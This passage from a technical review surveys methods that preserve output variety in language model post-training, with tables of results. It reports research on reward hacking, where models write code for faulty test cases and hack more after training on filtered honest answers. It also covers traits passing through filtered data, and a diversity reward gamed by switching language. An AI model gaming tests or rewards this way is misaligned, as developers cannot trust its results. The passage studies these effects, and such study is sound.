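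The filter preserved variety in wording more than variety in ideas. An embedding-based measure showed almost no difference between the conditions, and the filter did not improve results on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. It also scores each document separately, so a thousand stories about Elias in a lighthouse could all pass if no single story repeated itself. Removing near-duplicate documents would address some of that repetition, and Mitchell suggests combining the two methods.

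### Annotating the training text

SFT teaches a model both how to answer and which subjects to choose. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two. During pre-training, they insert short tags before each passage to describe its content, such as its topic, location and characters. The model learns to predict both the tags and the text that follows.

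During SFT, each example consists of a prompt, tags and a response. The researchers exclude the tags from the training loss, so the model learns to write a good response for given tags without learning to prefer the tags in the SFT data. When a user later asks for a story, the model first generates tags, such as a Baghdad setting, and then writes a story to match them.

One study trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters and measured the entropy of features of their stories, such as genre, location and the main character's name.

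| Model size | Base model | Ordinary SFT | With annotations | Part of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1B | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5B | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Average accuracy on nine standard tests stayed within about 1.5 points of that of the ordinary models. On school maths problems, the largest model scored 36.4% with annotations and 35.4% without.

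Springer and colleagues also tested whether the method makes a model less dependent on narrow SFT data. They fine-tuned 2.5B-parameter models on about 200,000 simple stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in the outputs followed the variety in the data. With annotations, it depended much less on the data.

The method's main drawback is that developers have to annotate the pre-training data, which Springer and colleagues did with a 30-billion-parameter language model. Adding tags only during SFT preserved much less variety. Skipping the tags when generating text also removed most or all of the benefit, so the model has to write them before every response.

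The experiments cover one round of SFT on fairly small models, so they do not show whether the variety would persist through RL or repeated training on the model's own outputs. If RL rewarded the tags along with the response, it could narrow the choice of tags just as it narrows other behaviour.

### Traits that pass through a filter

A filter can remove every visible sign of a trait from training data, and a model trained on that data can still acquire the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) investigates an effect of this kind that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A language model instructed to love cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a filter removed any output that contained anything else. After fine-tuning on the numbers, a model that had never received the instruction became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

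Nief and colleagues found that this effect is fragile. When they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of changing all of a model's weights, traits passed through the numbers only with some sizes of add-on. Traits did not pass when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test, mentions of wolves rose from 9% to as much as 50% when the model had the same prompt as during fine-tuning, but only to about 13% with no prompt.

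This doesn't settle how widespread the effect is. Cloud and colleagues also found it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own service, and the company does not disclose how that service trains them. A training loop can also meet some of the conditions for the effect, since each model is trained on the outputs of a closely related one, and the system prompt may stay the same throughout. Removing creature words from training data, as OpenAI did, might therefore leave some of the preference in the model, though nobody has tested this.

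### Honest answers from a bad prompt

A filter that checks only final answers can miss problems that are much easier to see. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Some test cases in their programming problems were wrong, so a model could pass by writing code specifically for those cases.

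The researchers had GPT-4o-mini solve the problems with a prompt that encouraged such hacks, but kept only the honest solutions. They then trained models on these solutions without the prompt. GPT-4o hacked more often afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates of hacking, hacked less often. Every model still hacked more often than it did after the study's standard training. Azarbal notes that hacking can increase in this way even when the training and test problems come from the same distribution.

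Faulty labels are unlikely to explain the effect. The dataset had only 146 examples, and Azarbal and colleagues checked many of them by hand, removing two or three hacks that the automated judge had missed. They also saw the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

The reasoning before the answers is a more likely cause. Half of the reasoning texts included a mention of a test case, and 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests. Training on an honest answer therefore also reinforced some of the thinking that leads to hacks, much as training on successful refunds reinforced the unnecessary download. The effect also appeared in models other than the one that wrote the solutions, which suggests that at least part of it came from this readable content. The researchers agree that it would be valuable to measure how much by training on the same answers without the reasoning.

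## Changing the reward, the update and the sampling

The remedies in the previous section change the data a model learns from. Developers can also keep the same data source and change how training rewards each trace, how it updates the model, or how the software samples from the finished model.

### Dividing the reward by the share

Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which cancels the advantage that plain RL gives to common behaviours. They call this method inverse probability scaling.

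The plain policy gradient changes the score of outcome *i* at the rate *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*). With scaling, *r*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ takes the place of *r*ᵢ. The average scaled reward is Σ *p*ₖ × *r*ₖ/*p*ₖ, which is simply the sum of all the rewards, *R*. Each score then changes at the rate

*p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ − *R*) = *r*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ*R*

This is zero when *p*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ/*R*, so each outcome ends with a share proportional to its reward, and equally good outcomes end with equal shares. Supervised fine-tuning would produce the same update if each outcome appeared in the data in proportion to its reward.

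The earlier model writes correct code 50% of the time and correct prose 20%, and fails the other 30%. *R* is 2, so the score for code changes at a rate of 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, the score for prose at +0.6 and the score for failures at −0.6. Prose therefore catches up with code, and the model ends up writing half code and half prose, with no failures.

The formula works less well when poor answers earn a little reward. If two good answers earn 1 each and 100 poor ones earn 0.1 each, *R* is 12, and the good answers together end up as only 17% of the outputs.

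### What scaling achieves, and when it becomes unstable

A language model's exact outcome probabilities are usually unknown, so Sinha and colleagues estimate them from each group of rollouts in GRPO. Suppose a group of eight contains five correct programs, one correct prose solution and two failures. The programs make up 5/8 of the group, so each gets a scaled reward of 1.6, while the prose solution makes up 1/8 and gets 8. The average reward across the group is 2, so the prose solution has an advantage of +6 and each program has −0.4. Training therefore makes the programs slightly less likely, although they are correct.

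They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles for language models, where software can list every valid answer to each puzzle. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that appeared in samples from the trained models.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean programs that fit observations | 9.5% | 61% |

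Scaling also helped in a search for drug-like molecules. With 10,000 reward calculations, the search with scaling found 7,371 different molecules above a quality threshold, while an established method found 5,695. At a stricter threshold, the search with scaling found 1,580 and the established method found 418.

Dividing a reward by a small share can make training unstable. An outcome that appears once in a group of 64 has its reward multiplied by 64, so a wrong answer that passes a faulty test can dominate the update. Sinha and colleagues therefore set a floor on the estimated share. With a floor of 0.2, no reward grows more than fivefold. They varied the floor and the group size on the causal graphs.

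| Rollouts per group | Floor of 0.01 | Floor of 0.1 | Floor of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| 8 | 27.5% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| 16 | 41.0% | 33.1% | 43.9% |
| 32 | 32.1% | 35.3% | 25.6% |
| 64 | 36.5% | 39.1% | 42.2% |

Some figures repeat because a low floor has no effect in a small group, where every sampled outcome has a share of at least 1/4 or 1/8. Sinha and colleagues recommend moderate groups with mild clipping, but the results show no steady pattern. With a floor of 0.2, recovery drops from 44% to 26% and then rises to 42% as the groups grow. These changes are much larger than the reported variation between runs. A developer would have to tune the group size and the floor for each task.

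The software must also identify when two rollouts have the same outcome. If it treats every story as unique, all eight in a group have a share of 1/8, and scaling changes nothing. If it groups maths solutions by their final number, a solution in code and one in prose count as the same outcome when their answers match, and scaling does not preserve either approach. Sinha and colleagues saw this in a grid with two equally good goals, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. With scaling, the agent kept visiting both goals but settled on a few of the paths to each.

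### What KL penalties and entropy bonuses preserve

A KL penalty and an entropy bonus are older ways to keep a model's outputs spread out. The entropy bonus adds β times the entropy of the outputs to the average reward, and the distribution that maximises the sum is proportional to e^(*r*/β). The table shows the distributions that several methods aim for in the same example. It treats code, prose and failures each as a single outcome and uses the starting model as the reference.

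| Method | Code | Prose | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 71% | 29% | Under 0.01% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Forward KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 69% | 28% | 3% |
| Entropy bonus, β = 0.1 | 50% | 50% | Under 0.01% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 50% | 50% | 0% |

All three KL penalties keep the ratio of code to prose at five to two. Strengthening the ordinary penalty holds the model closer to its starting point, which helped in one of the small maths models, but it also preserves more failures. The forward penalty is gentler on outputs that earn less reward, including outright errors. This fits *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), which tried several kinds of divergence in preference training and found that the ordinary penalty usually gave the best alignment with people's preferences but the least variety.

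The entropy bonus looks ideal in the table only because the example has three outcomes. In a language model, the bonus applies to individual texts, so if there are fifty correct programs and three correct explanations, an even spread over the correct texts gives code 94% of the probability. There are also far more wrong texts than correct ones. At a β of 0.1, a correct text is about 22,000 times as probable as a wrong one, but if there are a million wrong texts for each correct one, nearly all the outputs are wrong. Developers therefore use small bonuses, and in the grid experiments GRPO collapsed even with a small bonus.

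The KL penalty contains an entropy term, since the divergence equals the cross-entropy between the model and the reference minus the model's entropy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a proposal by Slocum and colleagues to give the two terms separate weights. With weight *a* on entropy and *b* on cross-entropy, the best distribution is proportional to π_ref^(*b*/*a*) × e^(*r*/*a*). If *a* is twice *b*, the reference probabilities are raised to the power 0.5, which turns a 98/2 split between two equally good answers into 87.5/12.5. This could offset the sharpening caused by judges' preference for familiar text, but it also narrows the reference model's learned gap in probability between sensible and senseless text.

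### Preferring good answers that are rare

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds variety into the choice of training pairs for DPO. Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The paper's method, DivPO, forms a pool of high-scoring responses and a pool of low-scoring ones, then uses the most unusual response in the high pool as the preferred example and the most typical one in the low pool as the rejected example.

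The setting ρ controls the size of the pools. Suppose a model writes many stories whose scores range from 0 to 10. With ρ at 30%, any story that scores at least 7 can be preferred, so a beekeeper story with an 8 can be chosen over a lighthouse story with a 10. With ρ at 0, the method is ordinary DPO.

The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. It named more than 10% of the people Astrid. They then trained versions of the model with pairs sampled either once from the starting model or repeatedly from the latest one. The table gives the number of different names, cities and occupations as an average percentage of valid responses. The starting model scored 24.1%.

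| Training method | Pairs from the starting model | Pairs from the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| DivPO, rarity judged by word frequency | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| DivPO, rarity judged by the model's own probabilities | 45.7% | 46.3% |

Training on the latest model's outputs closes the feedback loop, and it made DPO's loss of variety much worse. With DivPO, the same loop increased variety or left it about the same. Selection can therefore make the loop reduce or increase variety. But the experiment used a single prompt and the runs stopped at different points, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

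The paper's abstract reports "45.6% more diverse persona attributes", which is the difference in percentage points between 54.1% for online DivPO and 8.5% for online DPO. Online DivPO therefore produced more than six times as much variety. More variety is not necessarily more realistic, though. DivPO gave about 6,500 different occupations for 10,000 people, while in a real population many people share a job.

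In a second task, the models listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. The untrained Llama model then wrote full stories from the words. Across sixteen stories, the average number of distinct words was 708 with DPO's lists and 814 with DivPO's. With ρ at 50%, DivPO's average rose to 921, but quality fell below that of the untrained model.

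### Multiplying quality by difference

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to RL. Its method, DARLING, trains a classifier to judge whether two responses have the same meaning. A response's diversity is the fraction of the other responses in its group that differ from it in meaning, and its reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity.

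If eight correct solutions to the pens problem consist of seven programs and one prose explanation, each program differs from only one of the other seven solutions and gets a reward of 1/7. The explanation differs from all seven and gets a reward of 1. A wrong answer has zero quality, so it gets no reward however unusual it is. In contrast, failed runs could earn the bonus for varied agent runs.

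With large groups, an answer of quality *q* from a kind with share *p* receives a reward of about *q*(1 − *p*). Two equally good kinds therefore settle at 50% each. If both have quality 1, their answers then receive 0.5, while an answer of quality 0.1 receives at most 0.1. Poor answers therefore disappear even if there are a hundred kinds of them, whereas inverse probability scaling would have kept them.

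Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from logged ChatGPT conversations. They made another change to GRPO, leaving out the step that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the table, the win rate comes from a language-model judge, and the last column shows how many answers to a prompt differ in meaning.

| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
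|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Standard GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DARLING with the division | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

The fairest baseline for DARLING is GRPO without the division. Compared with that baseline, DARLING raises the win rate by 2.6 points rather than 6.5, but keeps nearly all of its gain in variety. The count of distinct answers is not fully independent evidence, because the classifier used for the count and the one used for the reward learned from the same human labels.

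The maths results avoid this problem, since pass@k depends only on whether answers are correct. On four sets of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 26.9% on one try after DARLING, compared with 23.4% after GRPO. With 128 tries, the figures were 61.0% and 53.4%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, DARLING's advantage over GRPO was 1.9 points on one try and 10.2 points on 128. Rewarding variety therefore also improved accuracy on a single try, probably because the model tried more approaches during training.

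### How rewording can satisfy a diversity reward

These methods are only as good as their measure of difference. "Three pens cost £2, so twelve cost £8" and "A dozen is four sets of three, and four times £2 is £8" solve the problem in the same way but share no sequence of four words. A measure that counts new four-word sequences gives both sentences the maximum score.

Li and colleagues tested such a measure by replacing their classifier with the fraction of a response's four-word sequences that appear in no other response. The win rate was almost as high, at 53.8%, but the number of distinct answers was only 3.59. On the maths problems, accuracy on one try fell to 22.5%, below that of standard GRPO. The model often earned the reward by switching to another language or adding comments about how hard the problem was.

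DivPO can have the same weakness when it judges rarity by words or probabilities. For the title "The Eyes of the World", ordinary DPO produced 31 different words across sixteen lists, and DivPO produced 58. The new words included "omniscient", "farsighted" and "perspicacious", which are rarer but not clearly different ideas for a story. A classifier that judges meaning is harder to exploit by rewording, but RL can still exploit its mistakes. Developers should check variety with a measure that was not used in training.

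### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Raising the temperature requires no training, and it helps if an alternative is merely uncommon. At a temperature of 1.4, an 80/20 split between code and prose becomes 73/27.

If training has made prose very rare, the same temperature of 1.4 does more harm than good. Suppose a model begins an answer in prose once in a million times. At 1.4, this rises to about once in 19,000. But temperature applies to every token, not just the one that decides between code and prose. Suppose that at each step 1,000 unsuitable tokens share 0.01% of the probability equally. At 1.4, their combined share is 1%, and the chance of at least one unsuitable token in a 200-token answer rises from 2% to 86%. Sampling rules that discard improbable tokens prevent such errors, but they would also discard the prose opening.

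Lanchantin and colleagues found that raising the temperature did not fix the repetitive names and sharply reduced quality. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) give a more extreme example in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to choose between options with fixed probabilities and read the probabilities it actually used. On some tasks, the log probabilities of the top two options differed by more than 14, so the most likely option was over a million times as likely as the second. Turning that into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's API allows at most 2.

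### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Changing the prompt can sometimes produce alternatives that raising the temperature cannot. In verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues ask the model for several responses to a request, for example five, each with a probability. The user or the software then picks one from the list. The prompt can also ask only for responses with a probability below 10%, which makes the responses more unusual.

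Zhang and colleagues argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request. It would therefore give the most typical joke when asked for one joke about coffee, but a varied set when asked for several jokes with probabilities, because a typical response to that request is varied.

For poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests, as measured with embeddings. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

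| Task | One response per request | List without probabilities | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list, while for stories it came from adding the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts more doubt on the value of the probabilities, because it found that a plain request to list all the answers did about as well as a version with probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request reached 93% coverage and the version with probabilities reached 87%. With Llama 8B, the figures were 92% and 94%. Much of the benefit may come from letting the model see its earlier answers as it writes the next one.

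Experiments with verbalized sampling also show that models keep some of the variety that post-training hides. Zhang and colleagues followed a 70-billion-parameter Tülu model through its training stages. After DPO, poems from direct requests had 24% of the base model's variety, while those from verbalized sampling had 67%. Larger models gained more variety from the method than smaller ones and lost less quality.

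Verbalized sampling can also improve training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 maths problems, which another model solved. They then fine-tuned three smaller models on the problems and solutions. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8% before fine-tuning, 30.6% after fine-tuning on problems from direct requests and 36.1% after fine-tuning on problems from verbalized sampling. The experiment covered one round of training, but it suggests that a developer can restore some variety to the data in the loop without changing how the model learns.

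Each request still starts afresh, so a thousand users could receive the same five suggestions. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* adds a memory to deal with this. The model writes a story with placeholders and then proposes five sets of names with probabilities. Choosing among these sets cut the chance that two characters shared a name by 89% on average across 20 models. The strictest version also counts the names it has already used and rejects common ones. This raised the reduction to 95% but used 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. The names became more varied, but the study does not show that the plots did.

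### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Jang and colleagues looked at why asking for a distribution works better than asking for one answer many times. When they told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

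The error is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and intended shares. Answering A every time when the target is 70% A gives an error of 0.30. Across five tasks, the average error was 0.03 when the model described the distribution and 0.43 to 0.52 when it sampled one answer per call. Rewording the instructions and adding step-by-step reasoning barely helped. A model can reason correctly that numbers up to 70 mean A, but it still has to pick the number, and its choice is not random.

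The instructions stated the target, so the model could achieve a low error for descriptions by repeating it. A test on 100 opinion-survey questions is more informative because the model had to estimate people's answers itself. The error was 0.22 when the model described the distribution and 0.46 when it was asked to answer as 100 different people. In repeated tests, 57% of these simulated people gave the same answer to a question in all 50 calls.

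Post-training seems to cause much of this gap. In the OLMo 2 models, the sampling error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RL. A Qwen model with further pre-training on code but no instruction tuning was no worse than its base model. These tests used GPT-4o and open models that are now fairly old, so they may overstate the problem in current models.

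If the possible answers fit in a short list, the simplest solution is to have the model state the probabilities and let ordinary software make the random choice. *Sample What You Say* (2026) instead trains the model to sample correctly, using RL that scores each rollout relative to the others in its group and to the stated distribution. One to three hours of training on a GPU greatly reduced the error, including for kinds of distribution not used in training, and largely preserved the model's other abilities.

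A story can be written in too many ways to list, so *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses RL to tie different kinds of answer to special tokens. Software can then request another kind by changing the token. *PRISM* (2026) also lets users control variety, and reports that the wider range of samples kept maths and programming rollouts varied during later RL.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Where it acts | Main cost or risk | Variety it can recover |
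|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability scaling | RL update | Unstable for rare outcomes, which software must be able to group | Even shares of equally good outcomes |
| Stronger or forward KL penalty | RL or preference training | Preserves more errors | The reference model's mixture |
| Entropy bonus | RL update | Favours random text if too large | Mostly wording |
| DivPO | Choice of preference pairs | Many samples per prompt, and some loss of quality at high settings | Whatever its measure counts as rare |
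| DARLING | RL reward | A classifier that may make mistakes | Different ideas or methods |
| Higher temperature | Sampling | More errors in every part of the text | Alternatives that are still fairly common |
| Verbalized sampling | Prompt | Longer outputs, and lower quality from small models | Alternatives the model can still list |
| Training on stated distributions | Extra RL stage | A few hours of computing | Correct frequencies for known options |

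A behaviour that has disappeared completely can still return only through reference data or new exploration. Methods that act during sampling do not change the model, so they affect the next round only if developers train on the more varied outputs.

Developers sometimes want narrowing. The pens problem has one correct answer, so a model that spreads its answers over several prices is worse. Software that reads an agent's tool calls needs them in one format, and a company may want every refund to go through the same checks. But even for problems with one correct answer, DARLING's results suggest that using varied methods helps while the model is still learning. A developer can collect varied rollouts for training and give users only the most reliable answer. If the answers shown to users later become the training data, however, the variety is lost again.
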